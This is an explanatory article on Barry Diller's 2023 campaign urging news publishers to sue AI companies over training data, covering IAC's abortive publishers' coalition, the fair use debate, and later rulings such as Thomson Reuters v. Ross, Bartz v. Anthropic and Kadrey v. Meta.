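# Barry Diller's 2023 call for publishers to sue AI companies over training data

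## What Diller said in 2023 and the publishers' group he tried to form

At a conference in New York on 10 April 2023, the American media executive Barry Diller told publishers to sue companies that were using their articles to build artificial intelligence products without paying for them. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than five months earlier. Diller wanted publishers to refuse AI companies the use of their work until there was a way to be paid for it. Over the following months he added that the American copyright doctrine of fair use had to change, and his company, IAC, tried to bring the largest news publishers into a group that could negotiate, lobby and perhaps sue together. The AI companies answered that fair use already allowed what they were doing.

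### Diller and IAC

Diller made his name in film and television. He had been chief executive of Paramount Pictures (Mollman, 2023, *Barry Diller calls A.I. ‘overhyped to death’*), and from 1984 to 1992 he ran Fox Inc, where he and Rupert Murdoch created the fourth national broadcast network in the United States (Ponsford, 2023, *Barry Diller joins News Corp and Axel Springer to fight ‘destructive’ AI*). In 1995 he bought into Silver King Communications, which had about $40 million in sales. That company became HSN, then USA Networks and, in 2003, IAC/InterActiveCorp, according to Diller's letter to shareholders in *Diller’s IAC becomes People Inc*. For most of that time it bought or built internet companies and then spun them out (Axios, 2026, *IAC rebrands to People Incorporated amid broader strategic shift*).

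By 2023 IAC was also a large publisher. Its online arm, Dotdash, had bought the magazine company Meredith in 2021, and the combined business, Dotdash Meredith, ran more than 40 titles, including People, Better Homes & Gardens, InStyle and Investopedia, according to Axios' *OpenAI inks licensing deal with Dotdash Meredith* (2024). IAC also owned the news site The Daily Beast. Much of what IAC published was advice on health, money, cooking and the home rather than newspaper journalism. Readers found this advice through search engines and advertising paid for it, so IAC was unusually exposed to AI systems that could answer readers' questions directly.

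Dotdash Meredith is now People Inc., and IAC became People Incorporated in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that July, still lists Diller as founder and chair.

### How a language model uses published text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. To collect that text, a crawler visits web pages and copies their contents, which is called scraping. The developer filters the copies and adds other material, such as books, to make up the training data. Software then cuts the text into short pieces, and the model predicts each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answers slightly more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, these numbers capture statistical patterns in the text rather than forming a library of articles,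 though models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The first step is the important one for copyright, because the developer copies whole articles before the model learns anything from them.

The evidence of how much journalism went into the early models is fragmentary, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The news media and AI* (2023). It pointed to research papers in which OpenAI and Meta reported relying heavily on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's collection of pages from public websites. The Allen Institute for AI analysed a snapshot of that collection in 2021, and The Washington Post later turned the analysis into a searchable index. Half of the ten largest sources were news outlets, including The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times found that its articles made up 1.2 percent of a recreated version of the data behind GPT-2, an early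 OpenAI model, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). That is a lot for a single newspaper. These findings, from a snapshot and a reconstruction, establish that news was in the training data, but not how much any later model depended on it.

Chatbots can also fetch live web pages after training. When Diller first spoke, ChatGPT's information stopped at 2021, and he warned that the danger to publishers would grow once it was up to date. In June 2023, according to CJR, paying users discovered that the chatbot's browsing feature could display paywalled articles if they gave it the address. OpenAI switched the feature off and brought back a modified version in September. As a simple technical defence, publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out. The Times and others began using it against AI companies that year, but it does not affect text that crawlers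 have already copied.

### What fair use means

Copyright ordinarily gives the owner of a work the right to decide who may copy it. Fair use is the American exception that allows some copying without permission. It is a defence in court, so after the publisher shows that the AI company copied its articles, the company argues that the copying was fair. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh.

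1. The purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the copier. Transformative use, meaning copying that serves a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favour.
2. The nature of the copied work. Copying from factual writing is easier to defend than copying from fiction, which is a disadvantage for news publishers.
3. How much the copier took, and how important that part was to the whole. Training normally takes entire articles, although courts have sometimes excused complete copying where the purpose required it.
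4. Market harm, meaning damage to the sales or licensing value of the copied work.

Judges weigh these case by case, without a formula. When Diller began his campaign, no American court had ruled on whether training a language model on news articles was fair use. He and the AI companies both based their confidence on older cases about other technologies.

### The public statements, April to September 2023

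Diller made his first statement at the Semafor Media Summit, where, according to Business Insider, Semafor co-founder Ben Smith interviewed him. He said that companies could "absolutely sue under copyright law", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Billionaire mogul Barry Diller has some advice for the media about A.I*. He also said the industry should tell AI companies that they could not scrape its content until they had worked out a system with some avenue to payment. He described himself as "very, very close" to taking action of his own. Semafor's Max Tani, writing the same day, understood that Diller was close to uniting publishers against scraping and was preparing to sue major technology companies, though Diller would not name them. Prakash, writing two days later, knew of no lawsuit against ChatGPT or any other chatbot. By August, while the publishers were still talking, the comedian Sarah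 Silverman and several novelists had sued OpenAI.

Diller went further on 10 May, when the journalist Tina Brown interviewed him at the Sir Harry Evans summit on investigative journalism in London. Some trade reports wrongly put these remarks in April. Brown raised fair use as a likely defence for the AI companies. Diller replied that it "has to be redefined", because it could not apply to what he called "an unfair machine that knows no bounds", according to Time. He also named News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Bild, as allies for the first time. Together they were leading a group that would try to change copyright law "if necessary" and would otherwise tell AI companies, as Ponsford recorded it, "you cannot take our material or we will litigate".

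The two speeches are not fully consistent. In April Diller treated existing law as enough for publishers to win. His call in the other speech to redefine fair use implies that it might not be, and the change would have to come from Congress or from judges willing to narrow the doctrine. He was not hostile to everyone on the other side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was a friend of his and sat on the board of Expedia, the travel company Diller chaired. In London Diller praised Altman as a steward of the technology while complaining about what ChatGPT had taken in.

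On 16 July Diller appeared on the CBS programme "Face the Nation", mainly to discuss the strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, asked whether he would sue. He said yes, on behalf of a group of "leading publishers" that he declined to identify, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2023). He said the only way to a business model for publishers was "either legislation, or litigation", and he expected a lawsuit to end in sensible legislation rather than in a courtroom. Brennan asked about a licensing deal the Associated Press had just signed, under which OpenAI would pay for the agency's content. Diller thought such deals were probably the future for publishers, but called this one "probably meaningless" as a solution.

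He also said that the answer was to "protect fair use", the reverse of what he had said in London. Fair use protects the copier, so a publisher in his position would want less of it. He immediately corrected himself to "protect the copyright", which is plainly what he meant. His tone had also become milder. He said that suing was "not antagonistic" and that Google and Microsoft also wanted a solution for publishers. CJR judged in October that he seemed to have softened his April position on litigation, but the CBS interview only partly supports that, since he still said that the publishers had to sue.

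Diller's last main statement of the year, made on CNBC in late September, was about the AI terms in the tentative contract that the Writers Guild of America had won after a 148-day strike. *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*, an Associated Press report (Coyle, 2023), quotes him as saying that the negotiators had spent months on the wording and produced "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". This was too harsh a verdict on the whole contract. Studios would have to tell writers when material they handed over came from AI, they could not require a writer to use AI software, and AI could not receive a writing credit. But his criticism had some merit on training data, the issue he had been pressing since April. The contract did not stop studios from training AI systems on scripts they owned. It left the question to the courts, and writers kept only the right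 to argue later that training had exploited their work.

### The coalition

While Diller was making these appearances, IAC was trying to assemble the group he kept referring to. The Wall Street Journal reported that several publishers were considering banding together, in a story that PYMNTS's *Publishers Considering Coalition to Combat AI Use of Content* dates to 28 June. The talks included IAC, News Corp, Axel Springer, The New York Times, Vox Media and Advance, according to MediaPost's *Search Under Fire*, a summary of the Journal's story. A coalition was still only a possibility. Besides training, the publishers were worried that chatbots would answer readers' questions directly and keep them from visiting publishers' sites.

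Four weeks later, on 23 July, *Publishers want billions, not millions, from AI* (Smith, 2023) reported that IAC, the Times, News Corp and Axel Springer were close to formalising a coalition that could lead a lawsuit and press for legislation. Joey Levin, IAC's chief executive, had a central role. The article does not mention Vox Media or Advance.

Smith also reported that technology companies seemed to hope payments in the tens of millions of dollars would satisfy publishers. Facebook had set a precedent between 2019 and 2022, when it paid for news each year, reportedly more than $20 million to the Times, $15 million to The Washington Post and $10 million to The Wall Street Journal, or about $45 million a year in total. The publishers thought that if the models depended on their work, their share should match the value the models earned, which to them meant billions of dollars across the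 industry. Nobody on either side would give a figure on the record, so these are expectations gathered from people close to the talks, not offers.

The members did not agree on how to get the money, either. Diller had been promising lawsuits since April. But on an earnings call on 10 August, Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, Diller's most important partner, spoke of his company's part in the group and said that he expected a good financial result "through consensual negotiation, not through litigation". Digiday's *Publishers push for negotiations with generative AI companies*, which covered the call, also reports Levin saying that the technology companies were negotiating in good faith.

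The Times was out of the group three days after Thomson's call. Semafor's *New York Times drops out of AI coalition* (2023) cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the paper had discussed joining but had never committed. If that is right, "dropped out" overstates what happened, and the July reports had counted the Times in too soon. News Corp and Axel Springer had apparently made the same mistake, since Semafor reported that both had expected the Times to take part. The loss mattered because a group that included the publishers of both the Times and the Journal could have claimed to speak for American newspapers across the political centre. But within days the Times's lawyers were considering a separate case against OpenAI, as Allyn (2023) reported in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl*, and the paper sued before the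 end of the year.

It is less clear when News Corp left. Digiday's *IAC and News Corp call out generative AI companies*, from November, reports that News Corp too had decided against joining, citing a July report in the Wall Street Journal. That is hard to reconcile with Thomson's remarks on 10 August. By 9 November, he was telling shareholders about "advanced discussions" with a range of digital companies, from which he expected significant revenue. On 8 November, Levin had said that a court would probably have to establish that AI companies had no right to the content before everyone could work out a settlement. He pointed to suits already under way but did not announce one by IAC or the group.

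Axios' *IAC warns regulators generative AI could wreck the web* (2 November 2023) reported that a formal coalition "never materialized", though publishers were still working together on the issue. In May 2024, Axios reported that the effort had collapsed because of conflicting business incentives within the industry. The publishers never filed a joint suit. The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, observed that same month that only the Times was still fighting among Diller's intended partners. Dotdash Meredith had just signed a contract with OpenAI.

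Axios did not specify the conflicting incentives, but some are easy to see. News Corp had negotiated payments from Google and Facebook in 2021, and Thomson had said in March 2023, before Diller's first speech, that he was in talks with an AI company. IAC depended on search traffic and had reason to want a working relationship with whoever would control search next. A lawsuit also carried a risk for every publisher. Mehtab Khan, a copyright scholar at Harvard, told CJR that suing at that stage would be a gamble, because a defeat could establish that training was fair use. A publisher that signed a licensing deal was paid however the courts ruled, and it could leave the lawsuits to others.

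Publishers in Denmark have since done roughly what Diller proposed. In February 2026 a body that represents almost all of the country's news industry announced a suit against OpenAI over the use of its members' articles, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The Danish publishers had an advantage over Diller's group because they had set up their joint licensing organisation in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and none of them had signed a separate deal with OpenAI.

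## Diller's argument and how the press and AI advocates answered it

Diller made his case in pieces, on stages and on television, and never set it out in full. He argued, roughly, that publishers nearly ruined themselves by giving their work away on the early internet and recovered only when they began to charge for it. AI systems that answer readers' questions would cause the same loss again. Publishers therefore had to refuse together to let AI companies use their work, and sue, chiefly to get Congress to act. Deals that publishers signed one at a time would not solve the problem. The economic part of his argument is stronger than the legal part.

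### The lesson of the free internet

Diller said in April of the early internet that the destruction "when it was declared a free medium was enormous", according to Business Insider's *Billionaire Barry Diller says the media should 'absolutely' sue AI makers* (2023). In London, he said that free news had brought The New York Times to "the hour of bankruptcy" and that paywalls had saved mainstream journalism, as Ponsford reported. On CBS, he said publishers had taken 15 years to get paywalls in place.

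Publishers did lose revenue. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a trade body for more than 2,200 publishers, told the US Copyright Office that newspapers' revenue from circulation and advertising fell from $57.4 billion in 2003 to an estimated $20.6 billion in 2020. Magazine revenue fell from $46 billion in 2007 to about $24 billion. But the Alliance also pointed to the few online platforms that control digital advertising, and free articles do not explain why advertisers moved to those platforms. By 2020 the Times had been charging online readers for nine years, so paywalls seem to have saved some publishers but not the whole industry. Paywalls are also an odd lesson for IAC to draw, since most of its titles relied on advertising shown to readers who paid nothing.

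Another difference makes Diller's warning stronger. In the 1990s, publishers chose to put their articles online for free and could later start charging. AI developers copied the articles without asking, and a publisher cannot easily remove an article from a trained model.

Some critics objected to the paywalls themselves. Jeff Jarvis (2024), who directed a centre for entrepreneurial journalism, asked senators what would happen to democracy if reliable news sat behind paywalls and only propaganda and spam were free for citizens and machines to learn from. He accepted that publishers were in economic trouble but argued that journalism also has a duty to inform people who do not pay, which Diller's account leaves out.

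### What happens to a wine review

Joey Levin, IAC's chief executive, gave the clearest example of the loss Diller feared. He worried that Google would answer people's questions with a chatbot instead of sending them to web pages. A review in Food & Wine, an IAC magazine, would then become a bare, unattributed recommendation of a bottle of Malbec. Levin told Smith, "The machine doesn’t drink any wine".

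Three separate things can happen to the review on the way to that recommendation.

1. **Copying for training.** A crawler downloads the review with millions of other pages, and the developer uses the copies to adjust the model's internal numbers. The review may leave only a slight influence on how the model writes about wine.
2. **Fetching in real time.** Someone asks for a good Malbec. The system searches the web, copies the review and passes its text to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
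3. **Answering in place of the visit.** The model names the bottle. The reader buys it without opening the magazine's page, and IAC earns nothing from advertisements there or from a link to a wine shop.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) treats both the training copies and the fetched copies as reproductions, for which the developer needs permission or a legal defence. An answer that repeats the reviewer's sentences would probably infringe as well. But the answer Levin described contains only the name of a wine and the opinion that it is good, and copyright protects neither. Copyright is therefore weakest against the use that harms IAC most, and IAC would have to challenge the copying that made the answer possible.

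Retrieving articles looks harder to defend than training on them. The Copyright Office thinks that training on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, because it turns the texts into a tool for many different tasks. It thinks that retrieving a news article to summarise it is less likely to be transformative. Publishers had pressed this point through Regan Smith (2024), the News/Media Alliance's general counsel, who sent the Office a separate paper on the additional risks of retrieval.

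Diller combined three complaints when he said in April that AI companies could not "scrape our content" and could not use it "in real time to actually cannibalize everything". He was objecting to AI companies copying articles, fetching them in real time, and giving answers that replace visits to publishers' sites. MediaPost also quoted him as saying that the world's information was being "sucked up in this maw and then essentially repackaged". He wanted to stop the copying, although he mostly feared the effect of the answers. This made him easier to rebut, because AI companies could defend training and say little about the rest. The two sides were still counting different things in court filings of September 2026, when OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs and the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge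 to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

Levin's fear was reasonable when he voiced it, because Google had announced in May 2023 that it would put AI-written answers into search. MediaPost's *Barry Diller Calls Generative AI 'An Unfair Machine That Knows No Bounds'* paired Diller's London remarks with a warning from Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, that the change could cut publishers' traffic and the commissions they earn on recommended products. Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, told Smith that it was "very early days" and that Google would favour features that sent "valuable traffic" to news sites. She also said Google was working on ways to give publishers choice and control, but she did not commit to paying them for training on their work.

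### Refusing together and suing for a law

Diller wanted publishers to take what he called a "mass position", according to Prakash. Publishers have reason to act together because none has much power alone. In its response to the Times's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) later said that no single source, including the Times, was significant for what its models learned. It also called news as a whole a tiny part of the training data, which would make even a joint refusal harmless. The News/Media Alliance had argued the opposite, finding that popular curated datasets gave publishers' content between 5 and almost 100 times the weight it has in Common Crawl's general collection. Neither claim shows how much worse a model would be without news, which is what the publishers' bargaining power depends on.

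A joint refusal also raises a legal problem that Diller did not discuss in these appearances, because competitors who agree not to deal with a customer can break antitrust law. In March 2023, Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Kennedy introduced the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill to let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms. MediaPost thought it could presumably cover chatbot providers too, but it had not become law. Not all of Diller's partners were as committed as he implied, either. A person familiar with the talks described Axel Springer as "one voice among many", according to a Financial Times report reposted as Today in the Markets' *AI has potential to be ‘destructive’ to journalism, media tycoon Diller warns*.

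On CBS, Diller described suing as a way to "stake a firm place in the ground" until there was a business model, and he hoped it would lead to legislation. He did not explain how, but presumably the risk of a large judgment would make AI companies prefer a settled rule, even one that cost them money. The digital-rights group EFF had a similar view of the lawsuits that followed, calling them "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations", but it expected them to end in settlements and thought the developers had the better legal argument.

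Many organisations opposed a new law. The Authors Alliance (2023) told the Copyright Office to "wait and see", because copyright had adapted to earlier technologies and statutes about new ones can age badly, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example. The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023) and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress's *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023) also held that the existing Copyright Act needed no amendment. The worry about timing seems fair to us in general, but waiting favoured developers, who could go on copying while the courts decided whether it was legal.

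The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body, also differed somewhat from Diller. It argued that unlicensed training was infringement under existing law. It wanted enforcement and licences, and hoped to avoid "protracted litigation".

### Why Diller dismissed single deals

When CBS asked about the Associated Press's contract with OpenAI, Diller called it "probably meaningless" and said it would not solve anything. He then said Google was offering publishers a share of revenue when the revenue was zero, and asked, "So what percent of zero would you like today?" With no revenue to share, negotiating over the percentage was pointless. Technology executives used the same fact as a reason not to pay, telling Smith that they had no business model for AI yet and no profits to share.

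But this is an argument against revenue shares, and the AP had licensed its archive. A publisher that negotiates a fixed fee gets paid whether or not the AI product earns anything. A better reason to think the AP's deal settled little is that, as Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* explains, a voluntary contract gives publishers no right to demand payment for a use that the law treats as fair. The AP's contract therefore did not change any other publisher's position.

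Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance was less dismissive. According to Axios' *News media advocate* (2023), she said that individual deals and collective bargaining were both needed, the latter for the many news organisations that were not negotiating their own contracts. This seems closer to the truth than "meaningless", because a deal can be worth having for the publisher that signs it even if it does nothing for the rest.

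### Fair use and "standing"

Diller said publishers could "absolutely sue" and later called for fair use to be redefined. These positions are consistent only if bringing a case is distinguished from winning it. A publisher that owns the copyright in an article, and has registered it, can sue over the copying. Business Insider noted that damages range from a few hundred dollars to $150,000 per violation, with the highest amounts for wilful infringement. Most of those who wrote to the Copyright Office accepted or did not dispute that collecting training data involves copying covered by copyright. Diller was therefore right that publishers could sue, but whether they would win depended on whether the AI company could prove that its copying was fair use.

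In September, Diller told CNBC that all publishers wanted was a ruling or law under which AI companies could never rely on fair use, "which gives us standing" (Newsio, 2023, reposting CNBC's report). Taken literally, this is wrong, because standing in law is a party's right to bring a claim, and fair use, being a defence, has no bearing on it. Diller probably meant standing in the everyday sense, a position from which to bargain. If AI companies could not rely on fair use, they would have to ask publishers for permission, which fits what he had said on CBS about staking out ground.

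The rule he wanted would still be drastic. Courts decide fair use case by case, and the Copyright Office describes a range of AI uses, from models trained for research or to moderate online content, which do not compete with the articles they were trained on, to models built to closely imitate the works in their training data. A ban on fair use for AI would treat all of these alike, and it would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

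Diller's slogan in London, "what you publish, you have a right to control", also goes too far. Copyright does not cover facts, and publishers themselves need fair use when they quote other people's work. *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech* (2025), from the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, lists news reporting, criticism and commentary among the purposes that fair use protects. The group objected to the opposite extreme, a declaration that all AI training is fair use.

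Diller's objection to "an unfair machine that knows no bounds" can be stated more carefully as a point about scale. A machine's scale can matter to the four statutory fair use factors, although its fairness is not one of them. The Copyright Office observes that a model can analyse perfect copies almost instantly and then produce new work far faster than any person. A reader who learns from a magazine does not threaten its market in that way.

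### "Overhyped" and still a threat

In the CBS interview in which he promised to sue, Diller called AI "overhyped to death". He was answering a question about the Hollywood actors' and writers' strikes, but The Decoder's *Publishers join forces to demand billions in royalties from chatbot providers* (2023) headlined its original story with the contrast between that remark and his decision to sue. Diller thought that AI would assist writers, not replace them. A machine could produce something that sounded like Shakespeare, he said, but it would not be original Shakespeare. He expected little to happen for one to three years, with the serious issues coming afterwards. Mollman reported that he was more worried about publishing.

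These views are compatible. A film studio sells the work itself, so AI has to produce a good film before it can take the studio's customers. A publisher that depends on advertising makes money from visits, and a chatbot can prevent a visit with an adequate answer, even if it writes less well than the wine critic.

The two views would be harder to reconcile in court. Market harm is one of the four fair use factors, so an AI company could quote Diller's view that machines do not replace original writing. He would have to reply that the harm comes from answers that satisfy readers without being good writing, but copyright often does not protect the material those answers take.

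### Who replied to Diller

Most of the coverage reported Diller's remarks without judging them. The Hill's *Diller confirms plans for legal action over AI publishing* is typical in quoting him at length, with the Silverman lawsuit and the AP deal as background. TIME added its own explanation that AI tools threatened publishers because users could get information from news archives without paying, in effect bypassing the paywall.

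Few replied to Diller directly. OpenAI declined to comment to Prakash in April and did not respond to Business Insider. Diller himself gave the closest thing to a company reply when he told CNBC that he and Sam Altman had discussed the matter and disagreed. He said Altman believed that fair use allowed him to take all of a publisher's work. In public Altman had been more conciliatory, telling senators in May that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used". Crider's statement for Google was about language models and publishers in general and did not address Diller's legal claims.

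Frank Gerratana, a partner at the law firm Mintz, told Business Insider that it was "not clear right now" how far generative AI raised copyright issues, and that courts might apply the law in unexpected ways. He was speaking generally, not about Diller, but his firm reproduced the comments on its site under the title *Billionaire Barry Diller Says The Media Should 'Absolutely' Sue AI Makers*, which can make them look like a response to him. The comments neither support nor contradict Diller's "absolutely".

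In a reader comment under MediaPost's *Diller Says* (2023), Douglas Ferguson of the College of Charleston answered Diller by name. He was amused to see media companies "barely pay their journalists" and then complain that somebody else was not paying for content. A comment under a trade article is weak evidence, and this one does not address the copyright question. But it does raise an issue Diller passed over, which is how much of any settlement would reach the people who wrote the articles.

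### The AI companies' case for fair use

AI advocates made their full case against Diller's legal position in statements addressed to publishers and authors in general, mostly submissions to the Copyright Office in late 2023. They conceded that training involves copying. OpenAI had told the US Patent and Trademark Office, in reply to a notice of October 2019, that analysing large bodies of text "necessarily involves first making copies". But they argued that the purpose of the copies is what matters. Articles exist to be read, they said, while developers copy them, without anyone reading the copies, to measure how words and ideas relate to one another across millions of texts.

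Several companies made this argument to the Copyright Office, which quotes them in its report. Google described training as taking works apart to model "mathematically how language works". Anthropic called it an analysis of statistical relationships unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not facts, ideas or the general patterns of a language. If the model keeps only these unprotected elements, the developer has taken nothing that the publisher owns, however many articles it copied for training.

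Older court decisions support this argument. When Google scanned whole books to build a searchable database, a federal appeals court found the purpose "highly transformative", because the search tool gave information about the books without replacing them. In *Sega v. Accolade*, another appeals court let Accolade copy Sega's computer code to learn what Accolade's own games needed to run on Sega's console. Chamber of Progress exaggerated when it said that such intermediate copying "has always been fair use", but courts had allowed it before.

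Another argument is that models are too small to store all their training data. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set held around 80,000 gigabytes of images. The model could still store particular works, however. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones that appear on many websites. It calls this a rare bug and accused the Times of manipulating its prompts to trigger it.

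Meta also made a practical argument that developers need too much material to reasonably license it piece by piece. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* adds that finding the owners and getting permission would be daunting for the richest companies and impossible for their smaller competitors. Diller's plan could therefore strengthen the companies he wanted to restrain. Publishers can partly answer this, since a few large media groups are easy to find and, as the AP showed, willing to sell. But that does not solve the problem of licensing the millions of small sites that are also in the training data.

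The weakest part of the AI advocates' argument is the claim that models learn only facts and patterns. The News/Media Alliance (2023) disputed this claim in its reply to the other submissions, and the Copyright Office agreed with the publishers on this point. Language models train on long stretches of text and absorb how writers choose and arrange words, which is much of expression. The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning that Meta and Chamber of Progress had made. A student who wants to learn from every book in the library still may not copy them all. This reply is somewhat weaker for articles that IAC publishes free on the web, because no reader has to buy them, although human readers do see the advertisements.

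Even at its strongest, the fair use argument defends training much better than it defends a system that fetches this week's wine review and summarises it. OpenAI seemed to recognise this difference in its negotiations. In January 2024 it said it had been discussing a "high-value partnership" with the Times to display the paper's journalism in ChatGPT in real time, with attribution, while maintaining that training on publicly available articles was fair use.

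## How courts and lawmakers have treated AI training since 2023

Copyright owners have brought dozens of suits against AI companies, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Publishers have sued, as Diller urged, but not as a united industry. Judges have ruled both for and against AI companies on training. Two judges who considered chatbots in 2025 found training highly transformative but disagreed about what counts as market harm, and neither case involved news. The suit closest to Diller's plan, The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still awaiting a ruling in early November 2026. Congress has not redefined fair use.

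### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

By July 2023, publishers were already watching a suit that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had filed in 2020 against the start-up Ross Intelligence. The suit concerned headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write above each court opinion. Ross was building a search engine for lawyers, and its contractor used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. Ross used the memos to train its software to match questions to passages. The software did not generate text or show headnotes to customers.

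Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross over 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained that Ross won on the nature of the work and the amount copied but lost on purpose and market harm. Bibas held that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough to show market harm. This helped publishers because it counted lost licence fees as harm.

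On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the result, in the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case about a company copying a competitor. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the court's reasoning on each factor:

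- **Purpose.** Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and so did Ross. Putting a training step in between made the use "minimally transformative, at best".
- **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross.
- **Amount.** Here the panel departed from Bibas. Ross had taken less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote.
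- **Market harm.** Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Rightsholders and fair-use advocates both expect the decision to matter. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, gives its view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

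The facts of the case limit the ruling's reach. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross's system was not generative and competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with the works in their training data. The court's reasoning about purpose seems most dangerous for a chatbot that fetches today's news to answer questions about it, since people read newspapers for the same reason. It is less of a threat to general training. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

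### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books used to train its chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. It kept all the digital copies in a permanent library and trained models on selections from it.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled on each kind of copying separately. He found that training was fair use because the model learned from the books to write something different. The creative nature of the books favoured the authors, but he thought copying them whole was reasonable for training. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, but they feared it would flood the market with competing ones. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schools teach children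 to write well. He also held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in training licences.

Alsup also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he did not excuse the pirated library, even though Anthropic later used some of it for training.

The finding on piracy led to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, Reuters reported. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 a work, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion, which presumably explains why it settled after winning on training.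 Publishers cannot treat $3,000 as a price for training, because Alsup had found training lawful. The settlement also means no appeals court has reviewed that finding.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, had sued because Meta downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria had no doubt that Meta's purpose was transformative. He found that the creative nature of the books favoured the authors, but that the amount copied favoured Meta because training worked better on whole books.

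The remaining factor was market harm, which Chhabria considered the most important. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but the experts could not get it to reproduce more than about 50 words. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since any fair use deprives an owner of a fee they might otherwise have charged.

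Chhabria was much more interested in an argument that the authors had barely made, which lawyers call market dilution. A model trained on books can produce competing books so quickly and cheaply that people buy fewer of the originals, even if no passage matches. Chhabria thought this would often defeat fair use, and he criticised Alsup for brushing it aside. But the authors had no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them. OpenAI still relied on the fair use decision against the Times in September 2026.

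### Why the judges differed

| Factor | Ross, on appeal | Bartz, training only | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Against | For | For |
| Market harm | Against | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence |

The rulings differ partly because Ross sold a research tool to Westlaw's customers, while Claude and Llama do many things that a novel does not. The nature of the copyrighted work made little difference, and in all three cases it favoured the side that lost on fair use.

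The facts of the cases do less to explain the judges' disagreement about market harm. Alsup looked for copies that reached readers. Chhabria would also have counted competition from large numbers of new works. Bibas counted the loss of a potential market in training data, which both California judges refused to do. A news publisher's chances depend heavily on which approach a court takes, and none of these rulings binds the New York judge hearing the Times's case.

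### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued in December 2023, four months after it stayed out of Diller's coalition. Others sued separately, and the courts combined the cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs now include the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six related newspapers, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The combined case is the closest thing to the joint lawsuit Diller wanted, but IAC, News Corp and Axel Springer are not part of it.

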